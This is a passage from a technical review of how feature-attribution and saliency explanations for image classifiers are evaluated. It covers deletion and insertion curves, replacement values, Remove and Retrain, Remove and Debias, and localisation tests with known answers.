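When Wang and Wang masked pixels of ImageNet images in random order, the output of the VGG-16 network at first fell faster than when they masked the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. By the usual standard, a random ranking, which uses no information about the network, would be a better explanation than Grad-CAM. The difference faded as they masked more of the image.

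They attribute the early fall to the scattering of random pixels. Grad-CAM's top pixels form a connected blob, so masking them leaves one hole in an otherwise normal photograph, whereas random masking covers the whole photograph with specks. The gradient, deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation also highlight scattered pixels, and all three did better than the methods that highlight connected areas.

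To separate the two effects, Wang and Wang selected Grad-CAM's top pixels and masked a random subset of them, in one illustration 9,000 of the top 12,000. This removes nearly the same evidence as ordinary Grad-CAM masking, but in a speckled pattern. The output fell faster than with either Grad-CAM or fully random masking, and the difference from Grad-CAM was largest when about half of the selected pixels were masked. Both the lost evidence and the specks therefore contributed to the fall. The experiment doesn't show exactly how much each contributed because, as Wang and Wang acknowledge, nobody can change the area, scatter and number of masked pixels independently.

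A network's internal activity also provides evidence that altered images are unusual inputs for it. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, gradually blacked out photographs of birds and plotted how a ResNet-50 represented them. When 40 per cent of a photograph was black, its representation was already far from those of 500 ordinary photographs. Blurring also moved the representations away, though apparently less far.

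The same altered image can be more unfamiliar to one network than to another, depending on how each was trained. Blücher and colleagues compared two networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture. The one trained on many artificially distorted images still predicted the correct class with confidence when flat patches of colour covered much of the photograph, but the standard one did not. The same deletion test could therefore measure mostly the effect of lost evidence in one network and mostly the effect of unfamiliar input in the other, and people can't tell which by looking at the altered images.

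Unaltered photographs can cause a similar problem. Samek and colleagues tested a scene classifier on images from MIT Places, which had supplied its training data, and from SUN397, which had not. The gradient's curve was worse than that of a random order on SUN397 but clearly better on MIT Places, at least for the first steps. They suggest that the derivatives were unreliable on SUN397 because the classifier had not learned to handle such images properly. If so, the gradient may have described the classifier's local behaviour accurately and still ranked the regions badly.

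Insertion scores depend more on images unlike the training data than deletion scores do, because insertion starts from an image with no original content. Picard and colleagues estimated how far each altered image was from the training data by measuring its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images fairly close to it.

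This casts doubt on an apparent strength of insertion, that its rankings on ResNet-50 hardly changed with the replacement value. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion favours whichever method most quickly turns a blank image into one the network processes normally, whatever value fills the blank image. The stable rankings may therefore reflect how the network responds to unusual images. The insertion rankings were less stable on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

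A better replacement value would remove all the relevant information and keep the image close to the training data. None of the values that Picard and colleagues tested did both. Those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. Even a blank image can contain evidence for a class. For most of the values, the network confidently assigned a class to an image filled with that value alone.

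### Curves and scores that support no ranking

Even with a fixed replacement value, a deletion test can fail to rank two methods, for example because their curves cross. In tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 reported in the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Integrated Gradients made the output fall by far the fastest at first, but the fall then stalled. The review links this to adversarial examples, images in which tiny changes mislead a network, and notes that occlusion and LRP did not produce them. If so, the steep initial fall reveals the network's weak points rather than the evidence it normally uses.

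When curves cross, which method scores better can depend on where the test stops. Suppose the output starts at 1 and falls to 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.35 for method A, and to 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 for method B. After two steps, the average output is 0.475 for A and 0.55 for B, so A is ahead. After three steps, the averages are 0.45 and 0.4, and B is ahead. Samek and colleagues stopped after altering 15.7 per cent of each image, whereas the algorithm from the RISE paper continues to the end. Stopping early keeps the images more like those the network was trained on, but the score then doesn't reflect how a method ranks most of the image.

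Wickstrøm and colleagues show examples for handwritten digits in which the curves hardly fall, although a steep drop is expected, and it is hard to say which explanation is better. Their MNIST scores suggest that this was common. If the scores are probabilities added up over 28 steps, as seems likely from the numbers, the average probability for LRP in the test with uniform noise was about 0.9, even though the test continued until noise had replaced the entire image. The poor score could mean that LRP missed the important pixels, or that the noise never removed the evidence. Replacing pixels with black would have a similar problem on MNIST, where most pixels are already black.

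A flat curve can also result from recording the wrong output. Some researchers track the classifier's accuracy, which changes only when another class scores higher than the correct one. Wang and Wang point out that a pixel can be very important for both the correct class and the class with the next-highest score. If removing it lowers both scores by the same amount, the classifier's answer stays the same. An attribution that correctly ranks this pixel first for the correct class would then seem to have failed.

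Deletion and insertion scores can also be identical for maps that look very different, because the scores depend only on the order of the attributions. The lists (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and (100, 0.2, 0.1) always get the same scores, although the first has three features of some importance and the second has a single dominant feature. Gomez and colleagues demonstrated this by rescaling the values of a map from Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. The four resulting maps ranged from a broad glow to a small bright spot, and all had the same deletion and insertion scores. A person looking at them would probably draw different conclusions about how much of the bird the network used.

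To take the attribution values into account, Gomez and colleagues proposed correlating each pixel's attribution with the change in output when that pixel is removed or inserted. For six explanation methods on ResNet-50, the correlation was moderate for removal (0.31 to 0.57) but near zero for insertion (−0.12 to −0.04). This test uses the same altered images as before, so a low correlation may still reflect the network's reaction to strange images. In the same experiment, the ordinary deletion and insertion scores ranked the methods differently. Grad-CAM++, another relative of Grad-CAM, had the best deletion score of the six, and Score-CAM had the best insertion score.

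### Combining the two removal orders

Blücher and colleagues try to make the rankings more consistent by combining both removal orders. They start from a control, the average output when regions disappear in random order, here called $R$. If $M$ is the average output for most-relevant-first removal and $L$ the average for least-relevant-first, a useful attribution should have $M$ below $R$ and $L$ above it. The combined score adds the two improvements:

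$$(R - M) + (L - R) = L - M$$

They are combined because each order is uninformative at one end of the scale. Suppose the replacement confuses the network so badly that $R$ is only 0.1. $M$ can't fall below zero, so even a perfect attribution can improve on random removal by at most 0.1 in $M$, but by up to 0.9 in $L$. If $R$ is 0.9, these limits are reversed. Consistent with this, when $R$ was higher in the experiments, the methods' most-relevant-first curves lay further apart (a correlation of 0.88) and their least-relevant-first curves lay closer together (−0.92). When $R$ was very low, the random order consistently beat established methods in both directions.

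With the combined score, the 40 set-ups produced seven different rankings, which disagreed only about neighbouring methods near the bottom. The scores also varied less across set-ups. For LRP, the variance was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate orders. Pihlgren and Främling used the same difference between the two orders in their study of segments and smoothing.

However, the score still depends on the replacement value after $R$ cancels, because $L$ and $M$ both come from altered images. Picard and colleagues calculated the combined score for 12 explanation methods and 10 replacement values and found the rankings as unstable as before. They suspect that Blücher and colleagues got consistent rankings because they had not tried replacement values that remove a lot of information.

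Methods that work by removing features have another advantage that the combined score does not eliminate. Blücher and colleagues calculated Shapley values using several ways of filling removed regions, then tested all the resulting explanations using one of them. The score was 0.47 when the explanation and the test used the same filling, and 0.40 for the worst mismatch. The linear model predicts such a gain, but it did not decide the ranking in this experiment, since even the mismatched Shapley values scored higher than LRP, the best of the gradient-like methods, which scored 0.35.

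### Choosing a better replacement value

The two teams disagree about what a good replacement value should do. Blücher and colleagues take a high $R$ as a sign of reliability, because the network can still interpret the image after losing some of its regions. The diffusion model had the highest $R$, so they consider it the most trustworthy filling, though it takes a lot of computation. Picard and colleagues think the output may stay high simply because the information is still in the image.

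One example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful attribution map highlights the snow, so the deletion test removes it. The image generator then fills the gap with more snow, based on the rest of the scene. The classifier's output stays high, and the faithful map gets a poor deletion score. In another example, the generator reconstructed almost the same picture from a random selection of pixels and from a structured one, so the two attributions would get the same score. The score therefore depends on what the generator has learned about typical scenes as well as on the features the classifier uses.

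A high $R$ is still useful for ruling out replacements that destroy the output regardless of the order of removal. However, it can't distinguish a network that still works well with missing regions from a generator that restores the evidence when it fills them. Telling these apart would require checking the filled regions for the suspected cue, which is possible for snow but difficult for a texture that nobody has thought of.

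Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement should depend on the model but not on the image under test. They compute one replacement image for each network by solving

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_{\ell}\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(m\,e^{i\varphi})\big) \right\|^2$$

An image can be described as a sum of waves. $m$ contains the average strength of each wave in the dataset, $\varphi$ contains the waves' positions, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns them back into an image. $f_\ell$ gives the activity in the network's last layer before the class scores. The optimisation shifts the waves until this activity is as close to zero as possible, while the fixed strengths keep the result statistically similar to a photograph. The resulting images look very different from network to network, which supports the argument that no single colour is empty for all networks.

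This replacement gave a better balance between removing information and staying close to the training data than the existing values did. The result follows partly from the method, because silencing the last layer also removes the evidence for every class, which is one of the two things Picard and colleagues measure. They also optimise a complete image, but the test combines parts of the original photograph with parts of the replacement, and the combination may be unlike the training data even if neither image is on its own. The optimisation may also not find the best solution. A better balance doesn't show that the resulting ranking of explanation methods is correct. Other researchers instead retrain the model on altered images, which has its own difficulties.

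### Averaging over settings, and training for the score

Wickstrøm and colleagues accept that no replacement value is correct and propose ranking the methods in every reasonable setting, then averaging the ranks, so that a researcher gains little from choosing one favourable setting. On a scale where 0 is best, the averages over their four datasets were 0.29 for LRP (standard deviation 0.14), 0.31 for KernelSHAP (0.31) and 0.41 for the gradient (0.30). LRP's lead over KernelSHAP means very little given these standard deviations.

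The average also depends on which settings count as reasonable. On ImageNet, the gradient had the best score in all four settings the paper tabulates in full, yet its average rank over all the settings was the worst of the three methods. Averaging requires a decision about whether blurring and two kinds of noise should have equal weight, and adding a third kind of noise could change the result. If most of the settings produce strange images, the average is stable but doesn't measure what it is meant to. The full table of rankings is more informative than the average because it shows whether a method's success depends on one kind of replacement.

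The newest difficulty is that some explanation methods are now trained to optimise the test scores. Schinagl and colleagues train a neural network to produce attributions that minimise the deletion score and maximise the insertion score of a given classifier. They average their results over black, grey and blurred replacement images, and acknowledge that the scores are sensitive to the choice of replacement. On a vision transformer, their method had a better deletion score than its closest competitor, TIS (0.138 against 0.142), but a worse insertion score (0.611 against 0.638). After three further rounds of optimisation on each test image, their method led on both, with 0.122 for deletion and 0.649 for insertion.

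A method trained this way could succeed by finding pixels whose removal disrupts the classifier's output. Schinagl and colleagues warn that optimising individual pixels would exploit weaknesses specific to the classifier's architecture, so they train on larger regions and penalise isolated peaks. They also report gains on other metrics and on a benchmark that compares the maps with the outlines of objects. The other metrics are better evidence than the scores the method was trained on, though those that also alter the image may reward exploiting some of the same weaknesses. The benchmark doesn't alter the images, but it measures plausibility.

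## Removing pixels and retraining the model

Deletion tests can be distorted because the altered images are unfamiliar to the model. One remedy is to train a new model on altered images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a test called Remove and Retrain, or ROAR. In July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still called it one of the more defensible criteria of faithfulness. However, the new model may use different evidence from the old one, and it can learn to recognise a class by the shape of the removed regions.

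### How the test works

The researchers compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets. They then take a fixed share of each image's pixels, those with the highest attributions, and replace them with the dataset's average colour. They train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Low accuracy counts in favour of the explanation method because it suggests that the method found the informative pixels.

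Hooker and colleagues removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They created 540 altered datasets, including those for a reversed version of the test, and trained five ResNet-50 networks on each.

Retraining greatly improves accuracy on images with pixels removed. The original network classified 76.68 per cent of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. With 90 per cent of the pixels replaced at random, its accuracy dropped to 0.5 per cent, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network could not use it.

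### A check with sixteen features

Hooker and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four contain information about the class:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The sign of the random number $z$ determines the class $y$. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in the first four features, so only these depend on $z$. A second random number, $\eta$, affects all 16 features in the proportions given by $\mathbf{d}$, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is independent noise.

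They fitted a linear model and removed features in the correct order of importance, in reverse, and in random order. The reverse order is the worst possible ranking because it removes the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly under this order, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy fell only after all 12 were gone, at 75 per cent removal.

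The check confirms that retraining locates information about the class. But the 12 other features can matter to the original model. They reveal $\eta$, which is roughly ten times as strong as the signal from $z$, and a linear model can use them to subtract $\eta$ from the four informative features. Removing the 12 features makes the original model worse, but a retrained model can manage without them by comparing the four informative features with one another. An explanation method that gave the 12 features some weight would describe the original model correctly but could do badly in Remove and Retrain.

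### Scores no better than random removal

The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. The last column comes from the reversed test, Keep and Retrain. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients for several noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

| Ranking of the pixels | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
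|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 53.38 |

With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than both controls. Their results were within 3.6 percentage points of one another on ImageNet, 4.2 on Birdsnap and 5.2 on Food-101. Hooker and colleagues write that these methods did worse than random removal at every level, but their full results show Guided Backpropagation doing slightly better than random on all three datasets when 10 per cent of the pixels were removed.

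Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. On Birdsnap, networks trained without the 90 per cent of pixels it ranked highest were still 65.0 per cent accurate, compared with 66.7 per cent for networks trained on complete photographs. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random removal on all three datasets, but Hooker and colleagues left the explanation to future work.

### What an unchanged accuracy can mean

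If accuracy drops after retraining, Hooker and colleagues consider it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original model. If it does not drop, they give two possible reasons, which the accuracy does not distinguish. The pixels may have been unimportant, in which case the explanation method chose badly, or they may have been important but duplicated elsewhere in the image, in which case the method may have been right.

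Photographs often contain duplicate information because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and a random tenth of the pixels was enough for 63.53 per cent accuracy. If someone paints over the hull in every picture of a boat, a new network can learn to recognise boats by their sails, even if the original network depended on the hull.

Hooker and colleagues propose removing pixels in stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would occur when the last copy of the information disappears. This worked on the artificial data. It is less helpful for photographs, because the last copy may survive even after 90 per cent of the pixels are removed. A drop also doesn't show which of the copies the original model used. Hooker and colleagues warn against using the test for models that ignore some features. Suppose features A and D are identical and a model uses only A. A perfect attribution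 ranks A first, so A is removed first, but the retrained model uses D instead and accuracy stays the same. For such models they recommend recomputing the attributions after each round of retraining, but they consider this unnecessary for deep networks.

A third reason is that attributions can be negative. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that removing pixels from the highest value to the lowest leaves the most negative pixels until last. These may be highly informative, as in the earlier example of the dark ball with a negative gradient.

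The ImageNet results fit this account. Networks trained on the top tenth of the gradient's ranking reached 67.63 per cent accuracy, and those trained on the bottom tenth reached 66.75 per cent. Both did better than networks trained on a random tenth, so informative pixels seem to lie at both ends of the ranking. Hooker and colleagues also squared the attributions, which ranks pixels by the size of their attributions regardless of sign. The three basic methods then did slightly better than random removal.

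Cai and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, removing pixels can make negative features more informative. Suppose grass appears in pictures of both cows and dogs, and counts in favour of "cow" and against "dog". The procedure removes the grass from the cow pictures, where its attribution is high, and leaves it in the dog pictures. Grass now appears only in dog pictures, so the new network learns to use it to identify dogs and scores well. The explanation method therefore gets a poor result, even though it described the original network correctly.

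### Keep and Retrain

Keep and Retrain preserves the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better explanation. Hooker and colleagues found that it hardly distinguished between explanation methods. On ImageNet, accuracy was between about 71 and 73 per cent for every method when the images kept the top-ranked half of their pixels, but ranged from 39 to 72 per cent when that half was replaced instead.

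These similar scores don't show that the methods are equally good. A random half of the pixels already gives 69 per cent, and the complete photograph gives 77, so even a perfect ranking could gain no more than 8 points. The scores spread out when only a tenth of the pixels remain, but the ranking then conflicts with the one from the removal test. VarGrad, the best method in the table at removal, was the worst at keeping, 10 points below a random choice, while Guided Backpropagation went from worst to best.

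Cai and colleagues dispute that Keep and Retrain is a weak test. They argue that the original comparison mixed signed and unsigned attributions, which exaggerated how well the removal test separates methods. Their own experiments, which kept a tenth of the pixels, suggest that Keep and Retrain can separate some methods on some data. On STL10, a set of small photographs, accuracy was 72.0 per cent for Integrated Gradients, 62.7 for SmoothGrad, 60.4 for the gradient and 60.2 for a random choice. On CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were effectively tied at 83.9 and 83.5 per cent, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 0.6.

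Cai and colleagues trust the keeping test partly because it ranks Integrated Gradients first, as they expect from that method's theory. This reasoning is circular if the test is meant to find the best method. They also filled the removed pixels with the starting value that Integrated Gradients uses, which may have given that method an advantage.

### Whether the test is about the right model

An explanation is supposed to describe the original model, but the accuracy comes from the retrained one. A reviewer of the paper by Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in the comments published by NeurIPS (2019). The reviewer's example is a model that classifies handwritten digits by looking only at decoy pixels in the corner of the image. A faithful map highlights the corner. Once the corner is removed, the retrained model learns to read the digit, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map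 scores badly. A map that highlighted both the corner and the digit would score better, even though the original model ignored the digit.

The test can also make the opposite error and give a better score to an attribution that contains no information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) constructs an image of two pixels in which the first pixel determines the class and the second is random. One attribution highlights whichever pixel the model treats as important. Another always highlights the first pixel, regardless of the model. The second attribution gets the better score because the test removes the highlighted pixel, which is always the only informative one. A drop in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the original model than Hooker and colleagues suggest.

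Cai and colleagues try to stay closer to the original model by retraining less of it. They freeze all the layers except the last, which turns the network's internal features into class scores, and adjust that layer on a tenth of the training images. This is about 100 times as fast as full retraining, but the frozen layers have never seen altered images. Preserving more of the original model therefore makes the score depend more, once again, on how that model reacts to strange images. With a random 90 per cent of the pixels removed from CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 63.3 per cent after full retraining, 42.2 per cent after adjusting every layer of the original network, and 19.1 per cent after adjusting only the last, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

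### When the hole reveals the class

The retrained network sees the remaining pixels and also where pixels are missing. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed how much the missing region can reveal. They use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ tells someone about $B$. With $I(A;B \mid M)$, that person already knows $M$. If $x'$ is the altered image, $C$ the class and $M$ the mask, a record of which pixels are missing, then

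$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add if the altered image were already known, and it offsets the second if it is hard to tell which pixels were removed.

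Suppose a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and each is equally likely. A good attribution highlights the object, so the test removes it, leaving only a plain background. The first term is then zero, and the second is one bit because the position of the hole gives the answer. If the hole is grey, the network can detect it, so the third term is zero and the total is one bit. The network can then classify every image correctly, so a correct attribution gets the worst possible score. If the filling hides the hole perfectly, the third term is one bit, the total is zero, and accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

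The same leak raises a method's score when the test removes the least relevant pixels first, because high accuracy is then good. Rong and colleagues describe a meaningless map that would get a perfect score by marking pixels for removal at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other. Since the leak lowers scores when the test removes the most relevant pixels first, changing the removal order can reverse the ranking of methods.

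On real photographs, the leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone for CIFAR-10, without any pixel values. With masks from a combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, its accuracy across the ten classes was almost 80 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images. The outline of a hole can also help a network that has not been retrained. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that blacking out a pair of sunglasses lowered accuracy much less than masking them with a technique that relies less on the outline of the hole.

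*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) objects that a retrained model can learn predictions encoded in the choice of features. It proposes EVAL-X, a separate model trained on inputs with features removed at random, so that the gaps reveal nothing about the class during training. However, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) selected words from film reviews using only a model's predicted label, and EVAL-X failed to flag that the selections encoded this label.

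*AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses a simpler remedy for tabular data. It averages the attributions over all the training examples and removes the same columns from every row before retraining, so the mask can't reveal the class. But this evaluates only the average ranking. If income decides a few loan applications and is irrelevant to the rest, the test can't show whether the explanations for those few applicants were right.

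### Remove and Debias

Rong and colleagues try to hide the missing pixels using what they call noisy linear imputation. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, where each direct neighbour has a weight of one sixth and each diagonal neighbour one twelfth. If some neighbours are missing too, the averages form a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. They then add a little random noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

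They tested this by ranking eight explanation methods twice, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once removing the least relevant first, and then correlating the two rankings. The table includes a third way of filling in the removed pixels, in which an image generator generates them.

| Filling | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, not retrained | Food-101, retrained | Food-101, not retrained |
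|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed average colour | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.32 |
| Noisy linear imputation | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| Image generator | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, the improvement with noisy linear imputation was large. The combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, for example, had ranked last of four related methods in one removal order and first in the other, but with this imputation it ranked first in both. Retraining made little difference to the rankings, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 between the results with and without it. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining and call the resulting test Remove and Debias, or ROAD. It evaluates one method in 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for Remove and Retrain.

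The results for Food-101 are much weaker. Without retraining, as in Remove and Debias, agreement between the removal orders fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves are often very close together on this dataset, so small differences can change the ranking.

Results from the image generator also cast doubt on the leak as the main cause of the disagreement. Its fillings were the hardest to detect on CIFAR-10, yet they did not give the most consistent rankings, possibly because the generator adds features that were never in the photograph. Rong and colleagues point out that full agreement may not be desirable, since a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

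### An advantage for blurred maps

The arrangement of the holes still affects accuracy when the holes are hidden. Song and colleagues compared two controls on photographs of 200 bird species. A retrained network was right 62.0 per cent of the time when they removed 90 per cent of the pixels at random, but 5.3 per cent of the time when they removed a single random rectangle of the same area. Neither control uses any information about the model, but the rectangle removes whole parts of the bird, while scattered gaps leave some of each part visible.

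This suggests that smoother maps should score better, and Song and colleagues tested that by blurring existing attributions. Blurring can't add information about the model, because it uses only the map. Yet it improved the Remove and Retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the Remove and Debias score in 78. A second smoothing technique, which replaces each value with the highest one nearby, improved the two scores in 74 and 76 comparisons respectively. Without added smoothing, the roughness of a method's masks accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

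The same effect may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues observed that both seem to remove whole objects. It would also fit VarGrad's poor result in Keep and Retrain, because one compact patch preserves less of a photograph than the same number of scattered pixels. A random order of pixels is therefore too weak a control for methods that produce compact maps, and random rectangles would be fairer.

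Song and colleagues recommend reporting the roughness of the maps along with the score. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) supports its new method with a Remove and Retrain test on CIFAR-10, in which accuracy fell to about 30 per cent after half the pixels were removed, well below the results for competing methods. Readers can't tell from the score alone how much of this lead comes from finding important pixels and how much comes from the arrangement of the removed pixels.

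### Rankings across models and datasets

Even if a test gave the same ranking in both removal orders, it might give a different one for another model. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) examined this in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, using a benchmark called Meta-Rank. They ranked eight explanation methods in 26 cases, each combining one of six networks, one of four datasets and one of the two removal orders. They did not retrain the networks in these main experiments.

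A rank correlation above 0.8 counted as strong agreement. This threshold is strict, because with eight methods, swapping first and fourth place lowers the correlation to 0.79. Agreement was strong in only 2 of 18 comparisons between networks, 5 of 18 between datasets, and none of the 9 between removal orders. LRP, for example, was the worst method for one network on ImageNet but did much better for two others.

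Duan and colleagues then repeated four of the cases with Remove and Debias, using a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images and an Inception-v4 trained on photographs of food, each with both removal orders. None of the correlations among the four rankings was strong, so Remove and Debias did not make the rankings consistent in these cases. Because the two networks differed in both design and training data, the experiment can't show which of these was responsible for the inconsistency.

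Rankings may vary between models because a method is more faithful for some networks than for others, not because the test is faulty. Within a single training run, the rankings hardly changed between the 100th and the 200th pass through the data, so the differences between models are probably not just noise. When Cai and colleagues removed the half of the pixels with the largest Integrated Gradients attributions and adjusted only the last layer, a ResNet-50's accuracy was 17 points lower than after random removal, while that of a Swin transformer, which has a very different design, was nearly 3 points higher.

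Duan and colleagues combine the 26 rankings into a single score for each method. If method $p$ beats method $q$ in a share $P$ of the cases, the difference between their scores should be

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Gradient times input came first with 2.32 and Integrated Gradients second with 2.07. If the scores use the natural logarithm, this gap means that Gradient times input beats Integrated Gradients in about 56 per cent of cases, or 14 or 15 out of 26, which is close to a tie. Someone who has to explain one particular network would find the ranking for a similar network and dataset more useful than the overall winner.

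## Tests in which the right answer is known

Removing pixels shows how well a model performs without them, but researchers still have to infer which pixels it was using. Some researchers instead design a test so that they know the right answer beforehand. They use boxes that people have drawn around objects, plant a feature that the model needs, or generate a whole dataset from a rule. All three designs rest on an assumption about what the model has learned, so a poor score can mean that either the explanation or the assumption is wrong.

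### Boxes and masks drawn by people

Many collections of photographs include a box around each object or a mask that traces its outline. Localisation scores measure how well a saliency map matches this region. Three are common:

- The pointing game depends only on the pixel with the highest attribution, which is a hit if it lies inside the region.
- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the region.
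- Intersection over union (IoU) compares the region with the map's strongest pixels. It is the number of pixels that belong to both, divided by the number that belong to at least one.

These scores can contradict one another. Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the object covers 20. Map A gives one object pixel an attribution of 10, the other 19 object pixels 0, and every pixel outside the object 1. Map B gives every object pixel 4 and a single pixel outside the object 5. The IoU here uses the 20 pixels with the highest attributions.

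| Map | Pointing game | Relevance mass accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hit | 11% | 0.03 |
| B | Miss | 94% | 0.90 |

Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call the pointing game "extremely loose" because one pixel is enough for a hit. Map B shows that it can also be too strict. In practice, the choice of localisation score can change which map ranks best, as it did in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a comparison of maps for a detector of AI-generated images. One map in that comparison beat the control on faithfulness but was worse than a random map at picking out the annotated pixels.

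The larger problem is that a box marks what a person would use, so a faithful map scores badly if the model relies on something else. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a network that recognises a baseball bat by the hitter and the glove. Even a highly accurate model can rely on such cues. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) cites work on a set of brain scans in which the tumour type can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) acknowledges the problem and reports deletion and insertion scores alongside localisation, but those scores have the weaknesses described earlier.

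### Comparing two models on the same image

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) compares networks with each other instead of relying on human expectations. Yang and Kim made 100,000 images by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images for each combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, and both were more than 90 per cent accurate. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to chance, while the scene network lost no accuracy. The known answer is therefore relative, in that the dog matters more to the object network than to the scene network.

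They scored explanation methods in three ways, each based on the average attribution inside the object's region:

- The model contrast score is the average for the object network minus the average for the scene network. It should be high.
- The input dependence rate is the share of images in which the scene network's map gives the pasted object less attribution than the piece of scenery it covers.
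- The input independence rate uses a dog-like patch, optimised so that adding it barely changes the network's output. It is the share of images in which the region's attribution changes by less than 10 per cent.

Grad-CAM did well on all three measures. The gradient did well on both rates but had a low contrast score, so its rank depends on which score a researcher chooses. Most other methods gave the dog-like patch much more attribution than the scenery in over 80 per cent of images.

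This last result isn't necessarily an error, although Yang and Kim count it as one. If the patch's head raises the class score and its legs lower it by the same amount, the output doesn't change even though the network responds to both. Because Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, a correct map would still highlight the head in that case.

They also tried to create ten levels of importance for the dog by pasting it into all the images of between one and ten scene classes. The dog is a strong clue to the class if it appears in only one, and useless if it appears in all ten. As a check, they removed the dog from pictures of bamboo forests. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points when up to six classes had dogs, but changed by no more than 2 when seven or more did. The check therefore supports two levels of importance rather than ten, so a method whose attributions fall smoothly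 as the number of classes with dogs rises is not clearly better than one whose attributions drop once.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, argue that these tests assume a network has not learned to use an irrelevant object. Yang and Kim's accuracy checks partly address this objection, because they measure how the networks perform without the object. But accuracy doesn't capture changes in confidence. Removing the object made the scene network more confident in 86.7 per cent of the images it had classified correctly, perhaps because the object had covered useful scenery or had counted as evidence against the scene.

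### Making the planted feature necessary

A network can ignore a planted feature if the original image already contains enough evidence for the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) prevented this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by randomly assigning the labels "positive" and "negative" to photographs of two similar bird species. They then altered only the positive images, for example by adding a watermark. Since the bird no longer predicts the label, a network that ignores the watermark should be right only about half the time, so one that is right 95 per cent of the time must be using the watermark.

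The score is the share of attribution inside the region $F$ that the alteration affects:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

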